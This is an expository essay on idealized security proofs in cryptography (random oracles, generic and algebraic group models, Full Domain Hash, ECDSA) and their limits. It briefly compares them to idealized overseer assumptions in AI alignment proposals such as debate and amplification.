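# The random oracle model as a precedent for idealized proofs in AI alignment

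## Hash functions, security proofs and idealized parts

Cryptographers use the random oracle model to prove that a scheme, such as a digital signature, is secure. The proof treats the scheme's hash function as a source of perfectly random answers, but engineers build the scheme with an ordinary program such as SHA-256. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) made the method explicit, and cryptographers have since disagreed about how much assurance such a proof gives once a real program replaces the ideal hash function. Some arguments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar structure. They show that a training method would work if the person judging the system were ideal in some respect. Cryptographers have about thirty years of experience with what happens when a real part replaces the ideal one.

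### What a hash function has to do

A hash function takes a string of bits of practically any length, the message, and computes a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256 computes 256 bits whether the message is a password or a film. Programs use the digest as a stand-in for the message. They sign the digest of a contract, say, because signing the whole file would be slow. That is safe only if nobody can produce a second contract with the same digest. ECRYPT's *Introduction to Hash Functions*, from a European network of cryptology researchers, lists three basic requirements:

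- Preimage resistance, or one-wayness: given a digest, it is infeasible to find a message that hashes to it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a message, it is infeasible to find a different message with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different messages with the same digest.

There are far more messages than digests, so collisions must exist, and the requirement is only that finding one be infeasible. Brute force limits how secure any hash function can be. Someone who tries messages at random needs about 2^256 of them to hit a given 256-bit digest. A collision takes far fewer, because each new digest may match any earlier one. Among n digests there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so about 2^128 messages are enough. The *SHA-3 Standard* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists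 these strengths for SHA-256, 128 bits against collisions and 256 against preimages, and a truly random function with 256 output bits could do no better. Against second preimages, SHA-256 is slightly weaker than a random function. Its strength drops as the message grows, to 236 bits for a message of 64 megabytes. Nobody can perform 2^236 operations, so the gap does no harm, but it is a first sign that SHA-256 differs from a random function.

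### Games and reductions

To prove a scheme secure, a cryptographer first describes an attack on it as a game. In a digital signature scheme, for example, the signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. In the game, the attacker receives the public key, asks the signer for signatures on as many messages as it likes, and wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message it never submitted. The scheme is secure if every attacker with limited computing power has only a negligible probability of winning. A probability ε(k), where k is the security parameter (roughly the length of the keys), is negligible if, for every exponent c, it stays below 1/k^c once k is large enough. So 2^-k is negligible, but 1/k^10 is not.

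Nobody knows how to prove such a statement unconditionally, and doing so would settle the P versus NP question. Cryptographers instead prove a conditional statement with a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no successful attack exists.

Claus Schnorr's scheme for proving one's identity is a compact example, and Wichs and Singhal (2017), in *Identification Schemes, Schnorr Signatures*, set out its proof. The scheme uses a group, for instance the powers of a number g modulo a large prime, chosen so that the powers repeat after q steps for some other large prime q. The secret key is a number x and the public key is h = g^x. Computing h from x is quick. Getting from h back to x is the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody has found a feasible method on ordinary computers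 when the group is large and well chosen. The prover, who claims to know x, and the verifier, who wants to be convinced, exchange three messages:

1. The prover picks a random r and sends a = g^r.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and q − 1.
3. The prover sends z = r + c·x modulo q, and the verifier accepts if g^z = a·h^c.

Cryptographers call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The verifier asks unpredictable questions, and the answers convince it of a claim it could not check alone. In a small example using the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps, x = 7 gives h = 2^7 = 13 modulo 23. The prover picks r = 5 and sends a = 9, the verifier sends c = 3, and the prover replies with z = 5 + 21 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. Both sides of the check, 2^4 and 9 × 13^3, equal 16 modulo 23.

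An onlooker learns nothing about x from watching this, because anyone can fabricate such a run without knowing x by picking c and z at random and then computing a = g^z / h^c. Fabricated runs have exactly the same distribution as genuine ones. But a person who can answer two different challenges, c and c′, with z and z′ for the same a must in effect know x, since x = (z − z′)/(c − c′) modulo q. In the toy example, the reply to challenge 8 would have been 6, and (4 − 6)/(3 − 8) is 7 modulo 11. An honest prover, unlike a fabricator, commits to a before seeing c.

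The reduction uses both facts. Suppose some program, after watching genuine runs, can impersonate the prover with probability ε. The reduction receives a number h whose discrete logarithm it must find. It gives the program h as the public key, shows it fabricated runs in place of genuine ones, waits for the program to send a, and responds with a random challenge. Once the program replies, the reduction restores it to its saved state from just after it sent a, and sends a fresh random challenge. If the two challenges differ and both replies pass the check, the formula above yields x. Wichs and Singhal calculate that this succeeds with probability at least ε² − 1/q, which is not negligible unless ε is. Because ε is squared, a program that impersonates the prover once in a million attempts yields a solver that works about once in a trillion, so at any particular key size the guarantee is weaker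 than the general statement suggests.

This proof is in what cryptographers call the standard model. It uses no idealized parts and assumes only that attackers have limited computing power and that certain stated problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, are infeasible to solve.

### From a conversation to a signature

An interactive proof needs a verifier who is present to ask questions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, describe why this is inconvenient for a company that wants to convince users it trained a model properly. Both sides must be online together, and the company may have to repeat heavy computation for each new user. Interaction is also a problem for signatures, which strangers must be able to check years later.

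Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed the remedy in 1986. In their transform, the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing what it has already committed to. To sign a message m with Schnorr's scheme this way, the signer picks r, computes a = g^r, sets c = H(a, m) with a hash function H, and computes z = r + c·x as before. The signature is (a, c, z). A reader verifies it by recomputing H(a, m), comparing the result with c, and checking that g^z = a·h^c. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2025) begins a common specification of the transform for the Internet Research Task Force, a research body for internet protocols.

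The hope is that hashing still forces a prover to choose a before learning c. A forger who starts from a guessed c succeeds only if H(a, m) happens to equal the guess, and changing a or m produces a new, unrelated challenge. With T tries, the chance of success is about T/q, which is negligible for any feasible T when q is near 2^256. This relies on the hash function assigning a uniformly random challenge to each a, which *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) gives as the reason it can take the place of the honest verifier.

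None of the three standard requirements guarantees that condition. If a hundred zeros are appended to every digest of a collision-resistant function, the new function is just as collision resistant, but its digests are easy to tell apart from random strings. Bellare and Rogaway made a similar observation about RSA signatures, for which collision resistance was known to be too weak an assumption. A proof for the Schnorr signature therefore needs a stronger assumption about H, and the random oracle is the strongest one available.

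### The random oracle and the two-step method

A random oracle works like a table of inputs and outputs that starts empty. Anyone may submit an input. If the input is new, the oracle draws a fresh random output, say 256 coin flips, and records both. If the input is already in the table, the oracle returns the recorded output. All parties, including the attacker, share the same table, and submitting an input is the only way to learn its output. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) defines the same object as a single function picked uniformly at random from all functions with the given input and output lengths. Parties who can only submit inputs cannot tell whether the oracle fills the table in advance or on demand.

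When the oracle replaces H, Hao's condition holds by definition, and the security of the Schnorr signature follows from that of the identification scheme. The reduction runs the oracle for the forger, guesses which of the forger's queries will end up in the forged signature, and answers that query with a live verifier's challenge. If the forger makes T queries, the guess is right about one time in T.

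Bellare and Rogaway's general method has four stages, which come down to two steps. A designer first defines the security goal in the random oracle model, devises a scheme and proves that it meets the goal. The designer then replaces every call to the oracle with a computation of a real hash function, a step called instantiation. Hao's specification, for example, calls for a secure hash function such as SHA-256, with a digest at least as long as q.

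Bellare and Rogaway wanted proofs for schemes that people would actually use. One earlier encryption scheme with a security proof applied a slow function such as RSA to a separate random value for each bit of the message, so a 1,024-bit message took 1,024 applications. Their own scheme applies such a function, f, once to a random value r, and sends f(r) together with the message masked by the oracle's output on r. They called the step of replacing the oracle with a real hash function "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They required that the scheme not refer to the particular hash function that will replace the oracle, and that the designer choose that function with care. They considered MD5 and SHA, the standard functions of the time, too structured to use unmodified.

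### False premises and uncertain ones

The proof for the Schnorr signature now rests on two premises. The first is a hardness assumption, that discrete logarithms are hard to compute in the chosen group. Nobody has proved this, and a clever algorithm could refute it, but it may well be true. The second is that H is a random oracle, which is false of every function anyone could deploy. Writing down a random function on 256-bit inputs with 256-bit outputs takes 2^264 bits, while the program for SHA-256 fits on a page or two. Bellare and Rogaway themselves noted that a function with a short description cannot really be random. The second premise is an idealization, meaning that people adopt it for the sake of a proof while knowing it is false of the real part.

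If discrete logarithms are hard, impersonating a Schnorr prover in the game above is infeasible. The same assumption does not guarantee that the Schnorr signature is secure with SHA-256, because the theorem about the signature applies to a scheme that uses a random oracle, which nobody can build. Canetti and colleagues constructed schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function.

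The theorem can be read in a way that avoids the false premise. *The Random Oracle Model*, an undated note from the University of Waterloo, recommends moving the assumption from the hash function to the attacker. On this reading, the proof rules out generic, or black-box, attacks, which use the hash function only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The theorem then makes sense as a statement about the real scheme, but it covers only some attackers. SHA-256 is public, and people who attack it study its code. They trace how a difference between two messages spreads through its 64 steps, and by 2026 they had published collision attacks on versions cut down to 38 steps, with an estimated complexity of about 2^104, compared with 2^128 for brute force. No such attack reaches the full function. A random oracle has no steps to trace, so a proof in the random oracle model does not cover attacks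 of this kind.

### Idealized parts in AI alignment

AI systems are commonly trained on the judgements of an overseer, the person or system that evaluates their outputs. For example, people compare two answers, and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. Such training can be no better than the judgements, and people judge poorly when the work is too long or too technical for them to check. Several proposals therefore give the overseer help. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and in amplification, a person passes subquestions to AI assistants. To show that such a scheme leads to good answers, a theorist has to specify what the overseer does, but nobody can specify exactly how a tired, persuadable person behaves. Theorists instead assume an overseer they can define, such as a judge who is always right about sufficiently simple questions, a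 person who can delegate without end to copies of the same arrangement (called HCH), or a predictor that makes the best forecasts its evidence allows. These assumptions are idealizations in the cryptographers' sense, because real judges make mistakes, real delegation stops somewhere, and trained predictors fall short of the best possible forecast. Training with actual people and models is the instantiation.

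## A random oracle proof worked through

Full Domain Hash, a signature scheme from the 1993 paper that introduced the random oracle model, has one of the shortest proofs in that model. This makes it easy to see which properties of the ideal hash function the proof relies on, and why no real hash function has them.

### The scheme

The scheme needs a trapdoor permutation, which is a function f that rearranges a set of values. Anyone can compute f, but only the holder of a secret can run it backwards. RSA is the standard example. The signer multiplies two large secret primes to get a modulus N and publishes N with an exponent e. Anyone can then compute y = f(x) = x^e modulo N. The signer can use the primes to compute an exponent d for which y^d modulo N is x. With N = 33 and e = 3, for example, d is 7. Then 14^3 is 5 modulo 33, and 5^7 is 14. At realistic sizes, cryptographers believe that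 nobody can find x from y without the secret, and this is the hardness assumption in the proof.

If a signer published d-th powers of messages as signatures, a forger could pick any number x and present it as a signature on the "message" x^e. The signer therefore hashes the message M first and publishes the signature x = H(M)^d, which a verifier accepts if x^e equals H(M). A forger who starts from x now has to find a message that hashes to x^e.

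"Full domain" means that H spreads its outputs over the whole range of f, so a digest is about as long as N. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) discusses a deployed standard that instead puts fixed padding in front of a 128-bit digest. The padded values make up at most 2^128 of roughly 2^1024 points, and no proof from the hardness of RSA covers them, even if the underlying hash function is ideal. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no attack on the padded version, but they preferred a scheme with a proof.

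### The reduction

Suppose a program, the forger, can forge a signature with probability ε after requesting q_hash hash values and q_sig signatures. The reduction receives N, e and a random number y, and must find the x for which x^e = y. It has to sign messages for the forger without knowing d, and ensure that a forgery reveals x. It does both by running the random oracle itself.

1. The reduction sets q = q_hash + q_sig, picks a random position j between 1 and q, and starts the forger on the public key (N, e).
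2. When the forger asks for the hash of its i-th message, the reduction picks a random r, records it, and answers r^e.
3. For the j-th message only, it answers y.
4. When the forger asks for a signature on an earlier message, the reduction returns the recorded r. This is a valid signature, because the hash of that message is r^e. If the forger asks for a signature on the j-th message, the reduction gives up.
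5. The forger outputs a message and a signature x. If the message is the j-th one, then x^e = y and the reduction has solved its problem.

If the forger skips the hash query for a message, the reduction makes the query itself. In the small example, take y = 5. For an ordinary message, the reduction might pick r = 2, answer that the hash is 8, and later give 2 as the signature. For the j-th message, it answers that the hash is 5. The only signature that passes the check is then 14, which is the number the reduction needs to find.

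The forger cannot distinguish these answers from a random oracle's. Since f is a permutation, r^e is uniformly random when r is, and y is random too. The forger therefore succeeds as often as in a real attack. The answers don't reveal j, so the forgery is for the planted message about one time in q, and the reduction solves the RSA problem with probability at least ε/q. With the padded hash, step 2 would fail, because r^e for a random r almost never starts with the required padding.

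### What the loss costs

The theorem implies that if nobody can solve the RSA problem with probability above ε′ in a comparable time, nobody can forge with probability above about q·ε′. Bellare and Rogaway give an example in which the forger makes 2^60 hash queries, which it can compute on its own machines, and obtains 2^30 signatures. If ε′ is 2^-61, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of forgery is at most about one half. No actual forger comes near that figure, but the proof does not rule one out.

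A longer modulus makes ε′ smaller and restores the guarantee. If ε′ falls to 2^-100, the bound becomes about 2^-40. Using a standard estimate of the work needed to break RSA, Bellare and Rogaway calculated that Full Domain Hash needs a 3,447-bit modulus to give the same guarantee as a scheme with an almost lossless reduction at 1,024 bits, a recommended size at the time. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length, so the longer modulus makes signing about 38 times slower.

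*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) kept the scheme and improved the proof. Its reduction can plant y in many hash answers rather than just one. It answers each hash query with r^e with probability p, and with y·r^e otherwise. A forged signature on a planted message is x·r, so dividing by r gives x. In the small example, r = 2 makes the planted answer 5 × 8, which is 7 modulo 33. The forged signature would be 28, and dividing by 2 gives 14. Planting more often makes a forgery more likely to be useful, but it also raises the risk that the forger asks for a signature on a planted message, which the reduction cannot supply. The reduction can answer all the signature requests with probability p^q_sig, so it succeeds with probability p^q_sig·(1 − p) times ε. The best choice, p = 1 − 1/(q_sig + 1), makes the factor multiplying ε about 1/(2.72·q_sig).

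The bound no longer depends on the number of hash queries. With 2^30 signatures and ε′ = 2^-61, the bound on forgery falls from one half to about one in 800 million, and by the same estimate a modulus of about 2,100 bits replaces the 3,447-bit one. The bound still depends on q_sig, but the signer controls that number. As Coron observes, a signer can refuse to sign more than 2^20 or 2^30 messages, while nobody can stop a forger from hashing.

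Coron later argued that no reduction that treats the forger as a black box could lose less than this. *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash* found a gap in that argument, which holds only for "certified" permutations, roughly those for which anyone can check that a public key defines a permutation. RSA at practical sizes is not one of them. The paper gives an almost lossless proof for the RSA version from the stronger Phi-Hiding assumption, and takes this to justify the shorter keys that people were already using.

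Bellare and Rogaway's remedy was to change the scheme. In their Probabilistic Signature Scheme, PSS, the signer mixes a fresh random seed into each hash, so one message has many possible signatures. The reduction chooses the seeds for the signatures it issues and prepares those hash values from known r, and it puts y into every hash value that the forger requests itself. The reduction no longer has to guess, and the loss becomes a small added term, 3q²·(2^-k0 + 2^-k1), where k0 is the length of the seed and k1 that of an inner digest. For a forger with 2^60 hash queries, the term is about 2 per cent when both lengths are 128 bits, as in the paper's example, and below 2^-133 when both are 256 bits.

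### Seeing the queries and choosing the answers

The reduction for Full Domain Hash receives every message the forger hashes and chooses the hash values. Cryptographers call these observing and programming the oracle. The proof depends on programming, because the reduction picks a signature first and then sets the message's hash to the value that makes the signature valid.

Other proofs only need the reduction to observe the attacker's oracle queries, without choosing the answers. One example is the proof for the 1993 paper's encryption scheme, which sends f(r) with the message masked by H(r). To invert f at y, the reduction gives the attacker y and a random string as the ciphertext. The attacker can learn nothing about the message without querying the oracle on the inverse of y, so the reduction applies f to each query and stops when the result is y.

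The reduction has neither power over SHA-256, which is a public program with a fixed output for every input and which the forger runs on its own machine. If the reduction announced r^e as the digest of some message, the forger could compute the real digest and see that the two differ. The cryptographers Gaëtan Leurent and Phong Nguyen have pointed out that, for this reason, no public function could satisfy the random oracle model.

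Some real hash functions can be programmed to a limited extent. Hofheinz and Kiltz (2008), in *Programmable Hash Functions and Their Applications*, built hash functions whose outputs contain solved or unsolved discrete logarithm problems with a certain probability, much like Coron's mixture of answers. Fischlin, Lehmann and colleagues (2010), in *Random Oracles With(out) Programmability*, judge that these functions allow too little programming for the proofs of Full Domain Hash or Fiat–Shamir signatures.

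### Models with fewer powers

Fischlin and colleagues compared three kinds of reduction to find out which proofs need programming. A fully programming reduction can set hash values freely. A randomly programming reduction can choose which random value goes with which input, but cannot choose the values themselves. A non-programming reduction sees the queries, but an outside oracle answers them.

Full Domain Hash needs full programming, since Fischlin and colleagues prove that no black-box reduction for it works with random programming alone. The reduction has to hand out hash values whose e-th roots it already knows, and a value drawn by someone else comes without its root. An encryption method by Victor Shoup has a proof with random programming but no black-box proof without programming. OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, needs no programming. An advantage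 of a reduction without programming is that one can run it with SHA-256 in place of the oracle. Fischlin and colleagues think that such proofs may be better evidence than ordinary ones, though they stress that the evidence remains heuristic.

Programming also matters more directly when the definition of security allows it. Cryptographers often define secrecy through a simulator, a procedure that fabricates a convincing conversation without the secret, as one can for Schnorr's scheme. If the simulator may program the oracle, some goals that are impossible with any real hash function become achievable. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of its claim, sent as a single message with no shared random string set up beforehand. *Augmented Random Oracles* (Zhandry, 2022) recommends letting simulators see the attacker's queries but not choose the answers.

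*Non Observability in the Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Bhaskar, 2012) takes away the other power, so the reduction sets up the oracle but never sees the queries. Full Domain Hash can still be proved secure, because the reduction can fix a secret rule beforehand that assigns every possible message its r and determines whether to plant y there. When the forger requests a signature, the reduction applies the rule to the message and needs no record of earlier queries.

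This approach is useful against attackers with quantum computers, who can evaluate a hash function on a superposition of many inputs, so a reduction cannot keep a simple list of their queries. Alamati, Maram and Masny (2023), in *Non-Observable Quantum Random Oracle Model*, proved Full Domain Hash secure against such attackers without observing their queries. They acknowledge that the schemes of Canetti and colleagues, which fail with every real hash function, are still counterexamples in their model, because those schemes do not depend on observing queries.

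### Why a proof without the oracle is out of reach

*On the Generic Insecurity of the Full Domain Hash* (Dodis, Oliveira and Pietrzak, 2005) rules out a large class of standard-model proofs for Full Domain Hash. These proofs treat the permutation f as a black box and assume only properties that a truly random permutation would have, such as being hard to invert. No proof of this kind works for any real hash function, even one chosen to suit f. The theorem excludes assumptions whose definition lets the attacker see f inverted at an unlimited number of points. The exclusion is needed because one could otherwise assume outright that "SHA-1 makes the scheme secure", which would make the proof trivial.

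The argument in *On the Instantiability of Hash-and-Sign RSA Signatures* (Dodis, Haitner and Tentes, 2012) uses a hypothetical box that forges signatures. The user submits the program of the hash function h and valid signatures on messages 1 to t, where t is at least the program's length in bits. The box checks the signatures and checks that h does not apply f to any of them while computing the hash values. If both checks pass, it returns a signature on message 0.

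An attacker on the scheme can use the box by asking the real signer for t signatures and submitting them. A reduction has no signer to ask. When f is a random permutation, the reduction can invert f only at points that it reached by computing f forwards, so to supply t signatures it would need all t hash values to be such points. Describing t random points takes more than t bits, which is more than h can hold. The box therefore breaks every version of Full Domain Hash but doesn't help invert f. A black-box reduction would have to invert f using any successful forger, including this box, so no such reduction exists. The reduction in the random oracle proof avoids this limit because it can keep the hash values in a private table of any length instead of a short public program.

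RSA has a property that an arbitrary permutation lacks, which is that the product of two signatures is a signature on the product of their hash values. The 2012 paper uses this property to prove security under the ordinary RSA assumption with a real hash function, provided that the designer fixes the maximum number of signatures in advance. The hash function's description grows with the square of that maximum, so allowing 2^30 signatures would require a description on the order of 2^60 bits or more. When the number of signatures is unlimited, the paper extends the impossibility result to proofs that use this multiplicative property but no other property of RSA, at least when the public exponent is sometimes prime.

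These theorems limit what can be proved, but they don't give an attacker a way to break the scheme. Nobody can build the box, and the 2005 paper acknowledges that it does not show RSA signatures with SHA-1 to be insecure. The 2012 paper still reported no significant attacks on the scheme with popular hash functions. The theorems also don't rule out proofs that look inside the black box. *Replacing a Random Oracle* constructs a concrete hash function for Full Domain Hash using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. The reduction can then hide prepared values inside the public code.

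## Ideal groups and the attacks they leave out

The Schnorr signature uses a hash function and a group, and cryptographers can idealize either. The proofs so far have assumed that discrete logarithms in the group are hard to compute. If cryptographers replace the group with an ideal one, they can prove this instead of assuming it. But no real group is ideal, and some attacks succeed only because of the difference.

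### Random labels

A group of prime order q consists of the powers g^0 to g^(q−1) of a generator g. Shoup (1997), in *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, assigns each exponent a different random string as its label. An attacker who wants the discrete logarithm of h receives the labels of g and h. It can submit any two labels to an oracle, which returns the label of the product or quotient of the two elements. The attacker may sort, store or compute with the labels, but because they are random, they reveal only whether two elements are the same. An algorithm that works in this model, called the generic group model, works in every group because it never relies on how the elements are written.

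One such algorithm, baby-step giant-step, finds a discrete logarithm in about 2√q operations. It lists the first √q or so powers of g, then divides h repeatedly by the next power until the result is on the list. In the group from the Schnorr example, the powers of 2 modulo 23, the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and h is 13. Dividing 13 by 2^4 gives 8, which is 2^3, so the logarithm is 4 + 3 = 7.

V. I. Nechaev proved in 1994 that algorithms need about √q operations if they can only multiply elements and test them for equality. Shoup used labels to extend the result to algorithms that also sort elements or look them up in a table.

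### Shoup's bound

Everything the attacker can build from g and h = g^x has the form g^(ax + b), where the attacker's queries determine a and b. In Shoup's proof, the oracle keeps a list of the expressions aX + b, with X as a placeholder for x, and gives each new expression a fresh random label. It picks x at random only after the attacker has given its answer.

The answer is then right with probability 1/q, because the labels contained no information about x. The simulation differs from a genuine run only if two different expressions on the list are equal at the chosen x, since they should then have had the same label. Two different expressions are equal for at most one value of X, so any given pair is equal at x with probability at most 1/q. After m queries the list has m + 2 expressions, which make about m²/2 pairs. The attacker's chance of finding x is therefore at most about m²/(2q),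 which Shoup states as O(m²/q). Windows on Theory's *From Discrete Logarithm Problem to Menelaus Theorem* (2014) gives an informal version, in which the labels are useless until one repeats, and the repeat reveals the answer.

For q near 2^256, an attacker who performs 2^80 operations succeeds with probability at most about 2^-97, and the bound reaches one half only at 2^128 operations. The theorem requires no hardness assumption and limits only the number of queries, so it holds even if the attacker's other computation is unlimited.

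The model can also be used to prove schemes secure. Shoup considered an attacker on Schnorr's identification scheme who first poses as the verifier and chooses its own challenges. At the time, cryptographers did not know whether the scheme withstood such attacks. Shoup proved that a generic attacker limited to m queries and conversations impersonates the prover with probability O(m²/q).

### Attacks that read the labels

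The elements of the small group are whole numbers below 23, and the index calculus method uses their factors to find logarithms. Since 2^5 is 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and 9 is 3 × 3, twice the logarithm of 3 must be 5 modulo 11, so the logarithm of 3 is 8. Multiplying 13 by 2 gives 26, which is 3 modulo 23, so the logarithm of 13 is 8 − 1 = 7.

At realistic sizes, the attacker collects many powers of g that factor into small primes and solves the resulting linear equations for the logarithms of those primes. It then multiplies h by powers of g until the product also factors into small primes. A generic algorithm cannot do this because a random label has no factors, and Shoup noted that the theorem does not apply to index calculus.

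Index calculus takes far less computation than a generic attack to find discrete logarithms modulo a large prime. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) computed a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime, a record at the time. They used the number field sieve, a refined form of index calculus. According to the lecture slides *The Number Field Sieve*, this requires about 3,000 core-years of preparation, after which each logarithm modulo the same prime takes one core about a day. At two billion cycles a second, 3,000 core-years is about 2^67 clock cycles. A generic attack on a group of prime order that size would need about 2^397 group operations. For a 512-bit prime, the slides give 10 core-years of preparation and 10 minutes per logarithm.

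Elliptic curves resist index calculus much better. The elements of an elliptic curve group are the points (u, v) that satisfy an equation such as v² = u³ + au + b modulo a prime p, together with a special point that acts as zero. A rule for adding two points replaces multiplication, so x·G, the sum of x copies of a point G, corresponds to g^x. The cryptographers Koblitz and Menezes report that for suitably chosen curves the best known algorithms are variants of Pollard's rho method, which is generic and takes about √q steps, so cryptographers expect 128-bit security from a 256-bit curve.

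Some elliptic curves are unsuitable because non-generic attacks work on them. Shoup's 1997 statement that only generic algorithms were known for elliptic curves was too broad, since Menezes and colleagues had already shown how to move the discrete logarithm problem from supersingular curves into a finite field, where index calculus applies. Smart (1999), in *The Discrete Logarithm Problem on Elliptic Curves of Trace One*, then broke anomalous curves, which have exactly p points over the field of p elements.

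Smart's attack extends the coordinates of G and of the target point from numbers modulo p to numbers modulo p². Multiplying each extended point by p gives a point that encodes a number modulo p, and adding such points adds their numbers. The discrete logarithm is the ratio of the two numbers. Multiplying a point by a 256-bit p takes a few hundred doublings and additions, so the attack takes on the order of a thousand operations, compared with 2^128. Shoup's theorem gives the same bound for an anomalous 256-bit curve as for a sound one, because the bound depends on no property of the group except q.

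Smart notes that anomalous curves had been proposed for practical systems, and *Generating anomalous elliptic curves* (Leprevost, Monnerat and colleagues, 2005) showed how to construct them at industrial sizes. Designers can avoid them by counting a curve's points and rejecting the curve if there are p. *Trace zero varieties and the ECDLP over extension fields* (Gorla, 2014) lists further attacks on special curves. Some use a pairing, which maps points into a finite field, and others apply index calculus to curves over extension fields. Each works on a particular family of curves, so designers can avoid the families they know about.

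### A false theorem about ECDSA

Index calculus and Smart's attack are much faster in certain groups than the generic bound permits. For ECDSA, the signature scheme that TLS and Bitcoin use, the generic group model led to a theorem with a consequence that is false for every elliptic curve.

An ECDSA signer has a secret key d and a public key D = d·G. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random k, computes the point R = k·G, sets r to the first coordinate of R modulo q, and computes s = (H(m) + d·r)/k modulo q. The signature is (r, s). The verifier computes the point (H(m)/s)·G + (r/s)·D, which equals R if the signature is genuine, and checks that its first coordinate matches r.

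If someone replaces s with −s, the verifier's point becomes −R. R and −R have the same first coordinate, so the check still passes. Anyone who sees the signature (r, s) can therefore produce a second valid signature, (r, −s), on the same message without knowing d. Cryptographers call such a scheme malleable.

Brown (2000), in *The Exact Security of ECDSA*, proved ECDSA secure in the generic group model. In 2002, Stern, Pointcheval and colleagues showed in *Flaws in Applying Proof Methodologies to Signature Schemes* that the proof also implies that nobody can make a second signature on an already signed message. They found no error in the mathematics. In the model, the labels of R and −R are unrelated random strings, so changing s to −s would invalidate the signature. On a real curve, R and −R share an x-coordinate, so the changed signature is still valid.

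A second signature on the same message is not usually considered a forgery, and Stern and colleagues stressed that they had not broken ECDSA. Still, the false conclusion concerns a standard scheme that was not designed as a counterexample. The same symmetry lets a dishonest signer produce one signature that is valid for two messages. The signer picks k first and then sets the private key to d = −(H(m₁) + H(m₂))/2r, so the verifier's point is R for one message and −R for the other. Publishing both messages with the signature reveals the key. Brown's theorem does not cover this attack because it assumes that the attacker does not choose the key.

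In *On the security of ECDSA with additive key derivation and presignatures* (2022), Groth and Shoup repaired the model for elliptic curves. Their labels are points of an actual curve, assigned at random except that opposite exponents always get opposite points. This makes the signature (r, −s) valid in the model too. They proved ECDSA secure in this model without treating the hash function as a random oracle.

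In their analysis, they also found an attack on ECDSA when two common shortcuts are combined. Cryptocurrency wallets derive many keys from one by adding public numbers to it, and some signing services compute R before they know the message. An attacker who sees R early can search for two combinations of message and derived key for which the same signature is valid, then request a signature on one and use it for the other. If there are enough derived keys, the search takes about q^(1/3) steps, or 2^85 for a 256-bit curve. The attack uses no special property of the curve, which is why they could find it with a generic analysis.

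Hartmann and Kiltz report in *Limits in the Provable Security of ECDSA Signatures* that all known security proofs for ECDSA rely on an idealized model, such as a generic group or a programmable random oracle.

### Groups without labels

A scheme proved secure in the model can also be insecure in every real group. Dent (2002), in *Adapting the Weaknesses of the Random Oracle Model to the Generic Group*, modified a secure signature scheme so that the signer reveals the secret key if the message describes a program that computes the group's labels. In the model the labels are random and no short program computes them, so nobody can write such a message. In a real group the program is public, so anyone can ask for a signature on it and obtain the key, even if discrete logarithms in the group are hard. Dent adapted the idea from Canetti and colleagues and concluded that generic-group proofs call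 for the same caution as random oracle proofs.

Dent's scheme works by inspecting labels, which Ueli Maurer's 2005 version of the model does not have. Maurer's version stores group elements in numbered rows of a table. A program can ask the oracle to combine rows or test whether two rows are equal, but it never sees an element as a string. Zhandry shows in *To Label, or Not To Label (in Generic Groups)* that the two versions, which cryptographers have often treated as interchangeable, give the same security results only under certain conditions.

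Schnorr's identification scheme works in Maurer's version because the verifier only multiplies and compares group elements, but the Schnorr signature does not, because the signer has to hash the element a, and group elements in that version have no string representation to hash. An earlier paper proved that no signature scheme is possible in Maurer's version, and Zhandry proves that pseudorandom permutations, which are keyed scramblings that look random, are impossible there too. Both can be built from real groups, so a proof that something is impossible in Maurer's version is weak evidence that it cannot be built from real groups.

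When a scheme exists in both versions and faces a single attacker, security in one implies security in the other. This can fail when there are several attackers who cannot communicate freely. For that setting, Zhandry constructs an encryption scheme that is secure in Maurer's version but insecure in Shoup's and in every real group. The problem Dent found also remains when the labels are left out. Zhandry gives an ordinary public-key encryption scheme that is secure in both versions but insecure in every real group. It applies ElGamal encryption bit by bit and leaks one extra bit.

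### The algebraic group model

Georg Fuchsbauer, Eike Kiltz and Julian Loss proposed the algebraic group model as a compromise in 2018. The attacker sees the real group elements and may use them in any computation, including index calculus. But whenever it outputs an element, it must also give a way to write that element as a product of powers of the elements it received. Proofs in the model are reductions, usually to the discrete logarithm problem.

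The Diffie–Hellman problem, which underlies a common way of agreeing on keys, is to compute g^(xy) from g^x and g^y. An algebraic attacker who solves it must also supply numbers a, b and c for which xy = a + bx + cy modulo q. To find the logarithm of h, a reduction puts h in place of g^x or g^y, chosen at random, and picks the other exponent itself. If b differs from y, the reduction can solve the equation for x when it knows y. If b equals y, the attacker's output already includes y. The attacker cannot tell which element is h, so the reduction succeeds at least half as often as the attacker.

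One of Zhandry's objections to the algebraic group model is that it is trivially broken if taken literally. If a scheme sends the attacker a group element with all its bits flipped, the attacker can flip them back and output the element, but it cannot show how to compute that element from the group elements it was given, as the model requires. Fuchsbauer and colleagues ruled out such inputs informally. Zhandry makes the restriction precise by admitting only security games that fit a label-free model like Maurer's, so the algebraic group model has the same limits as that model.

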